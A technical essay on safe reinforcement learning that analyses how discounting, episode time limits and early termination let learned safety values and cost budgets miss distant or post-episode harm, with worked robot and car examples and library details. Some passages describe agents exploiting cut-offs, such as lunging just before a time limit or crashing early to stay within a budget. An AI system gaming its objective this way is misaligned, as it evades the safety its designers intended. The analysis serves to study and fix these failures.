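Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on 38 benchmark tasks, training only on recorded data. Its average cost was within the limit on all 38, and it beat every competing method on 16. They used the new update for the tasks with random dynamics and the ordinary one for a deterministic driving simulator. Each update also kept the average cost within the limit on the other's tasks, so these results don't show that the new update was necessary for safety. The choice mattered more for reward in the driving tasks, where the average score was 0.69 with the ordinary update and 0.48 with the new one.

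The average cost can be below the limit even when some results far exceed it. On one task, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a reported spread of 2.10. If that spread is a standard deviation, at least one of the averaged results must have been more than six times the limit.

They also trained a simulated ship on about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 whenever it came within 555 metres of another vessel. In the most congested scenarios, the recorded human captains were that close to another vessel in 30% of time steps, and the trained agent was in 26%. The agent reached its destination in 88% of runs. The other ships replayed their historical routes and didn't react to it, so the test gives little evidence of how real traffic would respond.

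## How far ahead a learned safety value can see

Brahmanage and Kumar's method relies on a learned prediction of total future cost. Many other methods predict only the worst moment ahead, because for some hazards a single bad moment is a failure, as when a humanoid robot that had been steady falls over.

These methods start from a safety signal $\ell$, a number that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. For the delivery robot, it could be the required clearance minus the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The safety value of a state is the highest signal from then on:

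$$V(x_t) = \max_{k \ge t} \ell(x_k)$$

If $V$ is zero or negative, the robot stays safe forever. If it is positive, a violation is coming, and a backup controller can take over. This definition does not give late violations less weight than early ones.

Control engineers compute such values with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a system can stay out of danger. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that the usual grid calculation is practical only up to about six state dimensions, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reinforcement learning can handle far more dimensions, but it brings back the discount factor.

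### Why the exact equation is hard to learn from

The safety value satisfies its own Bellman equation, in which $x'$ is the next state:

$$V(x) = \max\{\ell(x),\, V(x')\}$$

To find the value of the safest possible policy, replace $V(x')$ with the lowest value that any action can lead to.

The equation has too many solutions. Suppose the robot is safe, with a signal of $-1$ forever, but the initial guess for $V$ is 5 everywhere. The update computes $\max\{-1, 5\} = 5$, so the guess never changes. Any other constant above $-1$ is also a solution. The update is therefore not a contraction, since two different guesses can stay equally far apart however often the algorithm applies it.

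Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, fixed this with a discounted version:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \max\{\ell(x),\, V(x')\}$$

In the random-lifetime reading of discounting, the first term covers the case where the episode ends at this step, so only the current signal counts. One update now changes the wrong guess of 5 to $-0.01 + 0.99 \times 5 = 4.94$, and each update shrinks its distance from the correct value of $-1$ by 1%. Fisac and colleagues checked learned values against analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

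### A certain violation that looks safe

Suppose the signal is $-1$ now and becomes $+1$ in $k$ steps, whatever the robot does. The true safety value is $+1$. In the discounted equation, the value one step before the violation is $-(1-\gamma) + \gamma = 2\gamma - 1$. Each further step back multiplies the value's distance from $-1$ by $\gamma$, so

$$V = 2\gamma^k - 1$$

The learned safety value is negative whenever $\gamma^k$ is below one half, where $k$ is the number of steps until the violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which a violation is unavoidable is therefore misclassified as safe if the violation is 69 or more steps away.

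An exact solution can miss violations, but it gives no false alarms, because the discounted value never rises above zero unless the signal does.

A late warning does harm only if the robot can no longer avoid the violation. Suppose the delivery robot enters an underpass that takes 200 steps to cross, has no room to turn round and opens onto a packed square. At the entrance, where the robot could still choose another street, the safety value is $-0.73$. The value turns positive 68 steps before the square, when the robot has already been in the underpass for 132 steps, so a backup controller that waits for a positive value takes over too late to avoid the square.

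Choosing the action with the lowest value, without any threshold, only partly helps. The robot would prefer a street with a constant signal of $-1$ to the underpass. But from 138 steps away, it would prefer the underpass, where a violation is certain, to a street where the signal stays at $-0.5$, which is a narrower margin but never a violation.

The 69 steps also depend on the scale of the signal. If the signal is $-a$ while the robot is safe and $b$ when it violates the constraint, then

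$$V = -a + (a+b)\gamma^k$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the value stops showing the violation when it is 10 steps ahead, compared with 239 steps when $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$. So the distance is shortest when a mild violation follows a long stretch with a comfortable margin. If a designer measures clearance in metres without capping it, the value might miss violations much nearer than the discount factor suggests.

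### Raising the discount factor during training

The usual remedy is annealing: starting with a low discount factor and raising it towards 1 during training. Early updates then correct bad estimates quickly, and later ones extend the lookahead from values already roughly right. In the example with signals of $-1$ and $+1$, the sign flips at 7 steps for a discount factor of 0.9, at 69 for 0.99 and at 693 for 0.999. The delivery robot needs a factor above about 0.9993 to detect at step 0 a violation on the last step of a 1,000-step episode.

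The discounted safety value approaches the true one only as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, which learns a safety value alongside a task value, therefore uses the sign of the discounted value "under $\gamma \to 1$" to identify its safe set. If training stops at $\gamma = 0.99$, the 69-step blind spot remains.

Raising the discount factor closer to 1 gives up the faster convergence that discounting provides. Shrinking an error by the same proportion takes about ten times as many rounds of updates at 0.999 as at 0.99. With annealing, learning at the high factor starts from a better estimate, but any remaining error still shrinks very slowly.

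### Separating lookahead from stability

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use one parameter for lookahead and another for contraction. Their $\lambda$ is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. For each update, the algorithm draws a random number of steps $n$, which averages $1/(1-\lambda)$, and takes the highest signal recorded over those $n$ steps. With probability $\delta^n$, where $\delta$ is below 1, it also includes the current guess for the state at the end. Otherwise it ignores that guess:

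$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{\ell_t, \dots, \ell_{t+n-1},\, b\}\right]$$

Here $b$ is $V(x_{t+n})$ with probability $\delta^n$, and otherwise a number so low that it never affects the maximum.

The old guess enters only through $b$, so each update multiplies the largest error by at most the average of $\delta^n$, which is $\delta(1-\lambda)/(1-\lambda\delta)$. Chen and colleagues prove that this makes the update a contraction and that its solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Raising $\lambda$ extends the lookahead and strengthens the contraction, because the update gives more weight to recorded signals and less to the old guess.

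Solving the equation for the example with signals of $-1$ and $+1$ gives the following comparison.

| Method | Violation looks safe from | Error multiplied per update by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 69 steps | 0.99 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 693 steps | 0.999 |
| λ-Reachability, $\lambda = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.99$ | 167 steps | 0.50 |
| λ-Reachability, $\lambda = 0.999$, $\delta = 0.99$ | 798 steps | 0.09 |

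The blind spot is smaller but still there. The method also needs longer recordings, and the highest signal over a long stretch varies more from run to run. These figures assume recordings of unlimited length, but the experiments capped $n$ at 200 steps.

### The humanoid tests

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom. They first trained the robot to walk, then trained a separate network to predict whether the robot would stay safe. This network didn't control the robot. In two tasks, on flat and rough ground, the robot counted as unsafe if its body dropped too low or tilted more than 45 degrees from upright. A third task added lightweight balls that flew at the robot from 2 to 5 metres away.

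The main baseline used the discounted equation with a factor that rose from 0.9 to 0.99. A second baseline learned directly from the worst signal in the rest of each recorded run. Chen and colleagues call it a "miracle baseline" because complete recordings are hard to get outside controlled tests.

Temporal recall measures how early the first warning came, as a share of the time from the start of the run to the violation. Value error is the mean squared error in the predicted worst signal. The last column gives the share of states classified as safe by the network, among those heading for a violation.

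| Task | Method | Temporal recall | Value error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | λ-Reachability | 99.98% | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| | Discounted | 22.05% | 1.04 | 49.3% |
| | Complete recordings | 99.99% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Rough ground | λ-Reachability | 97.92% | 0.08 | 6.5% |
| | Discounted | 21.94% | 0.40 | 59.7% |
| | Complete recordings | 99.35% | 0.09 | 2.7% |
| Flying balls | λ-Reachability | 99.40% | 0.13 | 6.1% |
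| | Discounted | 22.61% | 0.18 | 60.5% |
| | Complete recordings | 99.72% | 0.14 | 2.1% |

A network that always raised the alarm would have perfect recall and no missed states, so the value error is an important check. λ-Reachability's value error is much lower on flat and rough ground, but only slightly lower in the task with flying balls. The paper lists a single random seed for training these networks, so the small differences mean little.

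The large differences probably come more from slow learning than from the 69-step blind spot. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the sign in the simple example flips at 90 steps, not much later than 69, yet recall was between 96% and 100% on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues also blame slow learning. Each discounted update carries information about a violation back only one step, and training in simulation lasted just 2,000 gradient steps. With $\lambda$ at 0 and $\delta$ at 0.99, their equation becomes the discounted one with a factor of 0.99, and recall fell to between 22% and 26%. (The paper describes this case as having a discount factor of 1, which would require $\delta$ to be 1 too.) A learned discounted safety value can therefore miss violations much closer than its formula suggests.

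On a physical G1, the gap was smaller when people pushed the robot on flat ground, with recall of 81% for λ-Reachability and 62% for the discounted baseline. It remained large when they threw balls at the robot, with recall of 74% and 14% respectively. The best recall on flat ground was 84%, with $\lambda = 0.5$, which looks only two steps ahead on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make long predictions unreliable, while a ball's flight remains easy to predict.

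### Tests that survive discounting

The sign flips because the signal takes both negative and positive values. The discounted equation combines a negative value now with a positive one later, and the result can have either sign.

If the signal is instead 0 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones, a violation that is certain to occur $k$ steps ahead gives a value of $\gamma^k$, which may be tiny but is never zero. A state that can't lead to a violation has a value of exactly zero. Checking whether the value is zero therefore gives the right answer at any discount factor above 0. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, proposed an earlier discounted formula. Ganai and colleagues point out that it becomes identical to the one from Fisac and colleagues when the signal is 0 or 1.

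A sum can have the same property, as Massiani and colleagues observed for discounted risk. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, argue that discounting a worst-moment value loses the exact safe set, so they return to a running total. Their running cost is zero outside a target region and strictly negative inside it. In a deterministic system, the lowest achievable discounted total is negative exactly when the system can reach the target, because discounting multiplies each term by a positive number and so doesn't change whether the total is negative or zero.

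These results hold for exact values, but a trained network only approximates them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 500 steps has a value of 0.0066. A network accurate only to within 0.05 can't reliably distinguish this from zero, or detect any other violation 299 or more steps away. In practice the test needs a tolerance. Ganai and colleagues describe a vision-based racing method that treats a state as safe if its value is within a small tolerance of zero. With a tolerance of 0.1 and the same discount factor, even a test using exact values would miss a violation that is certain to happen but is 230 or more steps away.

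### Predicting safe arrival instead

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) predict safe arrival, rather than failure, using a small region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If a policy reaches that region in $N$ steps without failing first, its safe-arrival value is $\beta^N$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. If it fails first or never arrives, the value is zero.

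They prove that, in a deterministic system, the discounted value is positive in exactly the states from which the policy arrives safely. Discounting affects only how successful policies rank, favouring those that arrive sooner. With random outcomes, a positive value shows only that safe arrival is possible. For example, a value of 0.0066 at $\beta = 0.99$ could mean certain arrival in 500 steps or a 0.66% chance of immediate arrival.

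Approximation errors and positive thresholds matter here too, but discounting now makes the agent err toward caution. If a designer accepts only states with values above 0.5, the agent rejects states that would take 69 or more steps to reach safety. This limits where the agent can go, whereas the same threshold on a predicted violation would let it enter states that lead to one.

Yun and colleagues use the learned value to train a backup policy, but certify safety by simulating that policy forward from the current state with a known model of the system. A final layer adjusts the task policy's actions so that the backup can always reach the safe region within a fixed time. In 10,000 test episodes each for a lane-keeping vehicle and a quadrotor, the resulting policies never broke the constraint. When the researchers removed the layer from the trained quadrotor policy, it broke the constraint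 in every episode. The fixed simulation time also limits lookahead, but the method treats a state as unsafe if the backup would need longer.

### Safety over a random lifetime

Another safety value is the probability of never violating the constraint. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) discount this probability. They prove that, under the random-lifetime reading, the discounted value is exactly the probability that no violation happens before the episode ends, in both random and deterministic environments.

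If a robot that runs forever is certain to commit a violation in $k$ steps, its discounted safety probability is $1-\gamma^k$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 50% at 69 steps and 99.3% at 500. Requiring a probability of exactly 1 would rule out both cases, but the network in Li and colleagues only outputs numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1 would reject every action. They set the threshold slightly lower and hand control to a safety policy when the prediction falls below it. At a threshold of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen would pass if it were 459 or more steps away.

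Their agents had near-zero violations in simulated running tasks with a speed limit, over three random seeds. An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier violated the limit more often. But a runner that is going too fast can usually slow down soon afterwards, so these tasks provide little evidence of how the agents would handle hazards hundreds of steps ahead.

### Short discount factors in safety critics

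Networks that predict the probability of a violation are often called safety critics. Recovery RL, for example, uses one to decide when a recovery policy should take over from the task policy. If the critic gives a value of $\gamma^k$ to a violation that is certain to happen in $k$ steps, and values above a threshold trigger an alarm, then $\gamma$ and the threshold together determine how early the alarm can come.

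| Discount factor | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 21 steps | 43 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 229 steps | 458 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 2,301 steps | 4,602 steps |

For a robot that acts ten times a second, a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1 give about two seconds of warning. That may be enough time to brake for a pedestrian but not to avoid the underpass.

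A low discount factor can still be a sensible choice in a random environment. If every step carries an unavoidable 0.1% chance of a violation, the discounted probability of a violation is about 1% with a factor of 0.9, 9% with 0.99 and 50% with 0.999. At a threshold of 0.1, the critic with a factor of 0.999 would flag every state as unsafe, and the backup controller would stay in control permanently. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would stop the constant alarms, but the critic would then miss more of the distant violations that the higher factor was meant to detect.

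Chen and colleagues recommend matching the average lookahead to the usual time between the start of trouble and the failure. For a falling humanoid, this may be a second or two. A delivery robot faces hazards on several timescales, so a lookahead that suits braking will be too short to catch a bad choice of route.

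## Harm that falls after the last counted step

Discounting gives a distant violation a little weight, but an episode cut-off gives no weight to anything after the last step. If a kind of harm takes 20 steps to appear, the robot's last 20 actions can cause any amount of it without adding to the total cost. Those actions make up 2% of a 1,000-step episode but 40% of a 50-step one. Lowering the budget doesn't help, even to zero. A zero budget rules out late violations when costs are only discounted, but with a cut-off, a policy can meet that budget and still cause harm that appears one step after the episode ends.

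At the cut-off, the robot may be heading towards a crowd but still have room to stop, so whether a violation follows depends on what it does next. It may instead be moving too fast to stop, which makes a violation certain even though the recorded cost is zero.

### Policies that know the time

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small problem in which the best policy depends on the time remaining. The agent starts in state A, where staying gives no reward. Jumping to state B gives a reward of 1, but the agent can't leave B and receives −1 on every later step. An agent that observes the remaining time can learn to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't observe it does best by never jumping, unless the episode is only one step long.

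If the trap imposes a cost instead of a negative reward, jumping at the last step has a recorded cost of zero, which satisfies any budget. If the process continued for another 1,000 steps, the cost would be 1,000.

Trained agents learn this kind of timing. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to travel as far as it could in 300 steps. When its inputs included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This gained distance, but the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The task had no cost constraint, so this is evidence that agents adapt to the cut-off, but not that they evade a budget.

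A deadline can also encourage risks whose harm falls within the episode. In another of their tasks, a car waits in a queue and receives a reward only for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 80% and causes a collision with probability 10%. Assume that the car otherwise stays where it was. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking gives it the better chance of reaching the exit. With two steps left, it should wait first, which gives it a 90% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 88% if it overtakes at once.

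Hiding the remaining time from the agent does not reliably prevent last-moment violations. Pardo and colleagues note that observations such as the distance travelled can reveal the time, and that a network with memory can partly make up for a missing clock. They recommend showing the agent the remaining time whenever the task itself ends at the time limit, because otherwise the agent receives conflicting information about states that look the same. Showing the time improves learning, but it also makes last-moment violations easier to learn.

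### A crash that a one-second horizon misses

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². An obstacle blocks the road 8 m ahead, and there is no room to steer round it. The car needs $v^2/2a = 100/10 = 10$ m to stop, so it will crash whatever it does. Under full braking it covers $10t - 2.5t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, which reaches 8 m when

$$t = \frac{10 - \sqrt{20}}{5} \approx 1.1 \text{ seconds}$$

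The car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. But if the episode ends after 1 second, the car is still half a metre away and its recorded cost is zero.

The cut-off also removes any reason to make the crash milder. Braking above 4 m/s² keeps the car clear of the obstacle for 1 second. If the reward favours speed, the optimal constant braking rate is therefore just above 4 m/s². At that rate the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, with 80% more kinetic energy than under full braking.

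The problem grows quickly with speed. The last column of this table gives the distances from which a crash is certain but takes more than 1 second to happen under full braking.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distances with a certain but unrecorded crash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | none |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 7.5 to 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 17.5 to 40 m |

A horizon as long as the car's stopping time, $v/a$, would catch all of these crashes. This is 2 seconds at 10 m/s and 4 seconds at 20 m/s. It works because a stationary car can't hit a stationary obstacle. It fails if the obstacle can move into the car, or if the car has entered something like the underpass in the previous section, where the harm comes long after the last chance to avoid it.

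Researchers face the same problem when they label recordings. Chen and colleagues assumed that a humanoid that was safe at the end of a recording would stay safe, and warned that this assumption could bias their labels. Low and colleagues use labels that mean only that a run has not yet violated the constraint. Such a label would be accurate for the car at 1 second, but reading it as "safe" would be a mistake.

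### Ending every plan in a safe state

Roboticists call a state like the car's an inevitable collision state. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works out where these states begin for a robot driving straight at a wall. If $p$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $\bar{u}$ the strongest possible braking, the robot can avoid a collision only if

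$$p \ge \frac{v^2}{2\bar{u}}$$

The car has 8 m in which to stop and needs 10 m. The maximal safe set contains all the states from which the robot can avoid a collision forever. If the obstacle is moving, the boundary of this set also depends on how it moves, so a robot may be in an inevitable collision state while still far from the obstacle.

Model predictive control has a similar cut-off at every step, because the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. If the constraints cover only the planned stretch, the controller can enter an inevitable collision state, where no action can prevent a crash, before the crash appears in its plan. In reinforcement learning, the simulator may reset before the crash happens, so the agent never experiences it.

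Control engineers guard against harm after the last planned step by adding a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a safe set. From each state in the set, some action must keep the system in the set. After carrying out the first action of a valid plan, the controller can therefore always form another valid plan by keeping the remaining actions and adding one that stays in the set. This property, recursive feasibility, extends safety to all future time, although the controller plans only a short way ahead. It depends on an accurate model and on obstacles behaving as the model predicts.

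The simplest terminal set for a car contains only states in which it is stationary and clear of obstacles. With a horizon of 1 second and braking of 5 m/s², the car could never exceed 5 m/s, because it must be able to stop within every plan. Allowing any final state that satisfies the braking inequality removes this limit, so the car can travel at 10 m/s as long as each plan ends with enough distance left to brake. Both sets prevent the crash by making the car brake earlier, so neither helps the car that is already 8 m from the obstacle.

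Some aircraft cannot stop and wait. For these, *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) suggests using a set that a backup policy can keep the aircraft inside, such as a circular holding pattern. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) adds a predictive safety filter to a ship controller trained by reinforcement learning. The filter limits the ship's velocities at the end of the plan so that the ship can drift only a fixed distance afterwards, and it adds that distance to the required clearance. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) assumes that a car has a policy that keeps it in a safe set whatever other road users do, so a finite plan is enough if it reaches that set without a collision.

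The right terminal set depends on the obstacles, and calculating it exactly is too slow for a robot that discovers them as it drives. *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (2024) therefore trains a network to predict the set from local observations. Derajić reports that the learned sets improved collision avoidance, most of all with short planning horizons, as the car example suggests.

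In later versions of the method, the network predicts only a non-negative amount to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle. A prediction error therefore can't make a position inside a known obstacle look safe, though it can still do so for an inevitable collision state.

A designer can use the same idea in a cost constraint by applying the cost as soon as a collision becomes inevitable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for cars on slippery roads. The method learns from recorded driving to predict whether a car can stay safe over a finite horizon, then turns that prediction into a continuous cost. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the agent reached its goal more often than the baselines and kept larger safety margins. For the car 8 m from the obstacle,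 an accurate cost of this kind would appear at the start of the episode instead of 0.1 seconds after its end. However, the method learns its prediction with a discounted update, so its lookahead is also limited.

### What the cost critic learns at a time limit

A cheaper repair is to let the cost critic estimate what happens after the cut-off. The critic learns by moving its prediction for each state towards a target:

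$$y_t = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if the process has terminated} \\ c_t + \gamma \hat{V}_C(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{V}_C$ is the critic's current prediction of future cost. Using one prediction to train another is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues proposed this rule for reward and called it partial-episode bootstrapping. They say it is a common mistake to treat a time limit as a true termination. For cost, that mistake counts all harm after the limit as zero.

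Suppose the robot violates the constraint on 2.5% of its steps and would continue to do so forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected discounted future cost is always 2.5. A critic that can't observe the time and counts no cost after the episode's time limit would predict about 10% too little on average with 1,000-step episodes and 78% too little with 50-step ones. If the critic can observe the time, its error is concentrated near the end of the episode. Ten steps before the limit, it would predict 0.24 instead of 2.5.

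Pardo and colleagues found that bootstrapping makes a large difference for reward. Hopper agents trained with it in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

But the critic can predict later costs only if it can learn them from its training data. Suppose every training episode starts with the car 8 m from the obstacle and lasts 1 second, and the car always brakes enough to avoid crashing within that second. No episode includes a cost, so a critic that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly, and bootstrapping adds zero to zero. The critic needs some episodes that start closer to the obstacle and include the crash. Pardo and colleagues similarly recommend varying the starting states enough to make the predictions reliable.

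Zero is the right target for the cost after termination if the robot parks at its depot and switches off, because it won't crowd anyone afterwards. If it switches off while rolling downhill, it may still cause harm after the task has ended. A separate loophole is that an agent that can trigger a termination may exploit the zero that follows.

### What current libraries do

The main safe reinforcement learning libraries correctly distinguish time limits from true terminations when they train the cost critic. When an episode times out, OmniSafe (2023) adds the cost critic's estimate for the final observation, and it uses zero only after a true termination. Its algorithms that learn from stored steps also include predicted cost past a time limit. FSRL applies the same rule to its reward and cost critics. A few disabled lines in its code would have cut off only the cost predictions at time limits,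 so its developers apparently considered doing this. Bista's textbook code, by contrast, treats every ending as a true termination.

OmniSafe's Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, updates the Lagrange multiplier from the average recorded cost per episode. Each episode's cost is a plain sum that stops at the time limit. FSRL also uses recorded training costs, and the sample code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* uses the episode cost with a limit of 25. None of these updates includes the critic's estimate of costs after the time limit.

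This matters because the multiplier determines how much the critic's warnings count. In OmniSafe and SafePO, the agent learns from

$$\frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $A_R$ and $A_C$ estimate how much an action raises future reward and cost compared with the policy's usual behaviour. If all the harm falls after the time limit, the recorded cost is zero and $\lambda$ falls to zero. The agent then ignores the critic, even if the critic predicts the harm perfectly. Bootstrapping discourages harm after the limit only if violations within the episode keep $\lambda$ above zero.

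One fix is to add the critic's estimate of later cost at the cut-off to the recorded cost before updating $\lambda$. The designer would then need a budget that also covers harm after the episode, and an inaccurate critic could make $\lambda$ too high or too low.

Recorded datasets can reintroduce the original mistake of treating time-outs as terminations. DSRL, a collection of datasets for offline safe reinforcement learning, stores the two in separate fields. OmniSafe's offline data format requires a single "done" field, so whoever prepares the data must decide how to mark time-outs. Marking them as "done" would again set the cost after them to zero.

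### Side effects that appear later

Some harm appears long after the action that causes it, and the designer may not have thought to assign it a cost. Impact penalties are meant to discourage an agent from changing its surroundings in ways its task doesn't require. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) discuss an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, which will later carry it off the end and break it.

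One possible penalty compares the state after each action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on that step. Just after the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase is intact in both states. When the vase later breaks, the two states still match, because doing nothing on the latest step wouldn't have saved it. The agent is therefore never penalized for the breakage, even if it happens well before the episode ends.

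Krakovna and colleagues propose inaction rollouts to catch such delayed effects. After each action, the method predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing for a while, and compares this with what would have happened if the agent had skipped that action too. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent put it on the belt, so the agent is penalized as soon as it does so. The rollout can continue past the end of the episode. If the agent puts the vase down at step 995 and the vase breaks 20 steps later, a 20-step rollout still includes the breakage.

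The rollout also has a cut-off, so a 20-step rollout would miss a vase that takes 30 steps to fall. Doing nothing must also be a sensible baseline. In a moving car, doing nothing might mean coasting into an obstacle. Both futures would then contain a crash, and the penalty could fail to count any other damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use learned predictions instead. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise changes in how well it could pursue them. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

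$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

where $Q_i$ is the discounted reward the agent could earn on goal $i$ and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. If an action makes a later loss unavoidable, the penalty can apply at once, though discounting shrinks it.

The vase is harder for this formula because the agent could still take it off the belt. Suppose one of the auxiliary goals is to keep the vase intact. Putting it on the belt barely changes $Q_i$, since an agent pursuing that goal would pick it up again. If the agent walks away instead, it eventually reaches the last step at which it could save the vase. Doing nothing on that step would lose the vase too, so the penalty for the loss is again zero. An inaction rollout catches this case because it assumes that the agent won't come back for the vase. For the same reason, it penalises an agent that would have picked the vase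 up in time.

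## Ending episodes early and offsetting one episode against another

Some episodes end because of something the agent does, such as crashing. The agent incurs no further cost after that, so ending an episode early can be an easy way to meet a cost budget.

### When crashing beats carrying on

Suppose the delivery robot works on a crowded route where it can't avoid violating the constraint on 5% of its steps. A full 1,000-step episode then brings 50 violations, twice the budget of 25. A crash has a cost of 1, like any other violation, and ends the episode. If the robot crashes on the first step in 52% of its episodes and completes the others, its average cost is

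$$0.52 \times 1 + 0.48 \times 50 = 24.52$$

which is within the budget. But it still violates the constraint on about 5% of the steps it operates, and more than half of its episodes now end in a crash. Parking would be better still, because it costs nothing, so crashing is attractive only if the robot can't stop safely or hasn't learned to.

The same preference can appear in the training objective. Suppose the robot earns an average reward of 0.07 per step and the Lagrange multiplier is 2. Its violations then incur an average penalty of 0.1 per step, for a net loss of 0.03. With a discount factor of 0.99 and many steps remaining, continuing is worth about $-3$, while crashing is worth $-2$. Crashing is better whenever at least 110 steps remain.

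The designer can prevent this by giving a crash a cost at least as high as that of the violations it avoids. Here the discounted cost of carrying on is at most 5, so if a crash has a cost of 5 or more, the robot never gains by crashing, whatever the multiplier.

If every violation ends the episode, the recorded cost can never exceed 1, so a budget of 25 allows a violation in every episode. The designer has to replace that budget with a limit on the probability of a violation, such as 0.01. Even then, brushing past a pedestrian and hitting one at full speed both cost 1. Unless the cost depends on severity, the constraint doesn't train the robot to make an unavoidable violation milder.

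### Using termination as a penalty

Ending an episode also ends the agent's reward. If the agent expects to earn more by continuing, termination is a loss, and some methods use that loss to enforce constraints.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, end an episode as soon as its accumulated cost exceeds the budget, and give the agent a final reward $r_e$. They prove that in a deterministic task, a low enough $r_e$ makes the best policy the same as in the original constrained problem. Let $V^*$ be the highest total reward of any policy that stays within budget, and $R_\pi$ the reward that a policy $\pi$ collects before going over budget. Leaving out discounting, breaking the budget never pays if

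$$r_e < V^* - \max_{\pi} R_\pi$$

Their maze experiments show why the final reward matters during training. The agent loses 0.1 per step until it reaches a goal, and an episode lasts 32 steps, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to find the goal can expect to lose up to 3.2. With a final reward of $-1$, it would do better to step into lava whenever more than 10 steps remained. Sun and colleagues used $-10$ in the mazes, which is worse than anything the agent could lose by continuing. Their method succeeded in 10 out of 10 cases on the easy maze and 8 out of 10 on the hard one, while the best competing results were 4 and 2.

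A finite $r_e$ gives a weaker guarantee when outcomes are random, because the agent will accept a small chance of termination for enough extra reward. A very low $r_e$ has drawbacks too, since lowering it in the experiments reduced reward as well as cost.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method on Safety Gym tasks with budgets of 25 and 50, but trained the agents with a budget of zero, ending each episode at the first cost. On the car task, this produced lower cost and higher reward than letting the agent track its remaining budget and time. They acknowledge that training with a zero budget can't work when the agent must incur some cost to complete the task, for example by crossing a costly strip around its starting point.

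Early termination also means that the agent visits few states in training. Sun and colleagues gave their agents a memory of recent steps to help them generalise from those few states. But if every training episode stops at the first violation, a delivery robot never practises getting out of a crowd, which it will need to do once deployed, because it will keep working after a violation.

### Terminations that depend on severity

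Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, let training continue after a violation. Their method, constraints as terminations, trains the agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} \gamma(1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

The termination probability $\delta_k$ rises with the size of the violation at step $k$, up to a maximum that the designer sets for each constraint. Instead of stopping the simulation, the algorithm multiplies the reward from that step onwards by $1-\delta_k$, so the agent can still learn to recover.

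With a maximum of 0.25, the worst violation removes a quarter of the future reward, and a second one removes a quarter of what is left. The agent therefore still has a reason to avoid further violations, unlike a Sauté RL agent that has exceeded its budget.

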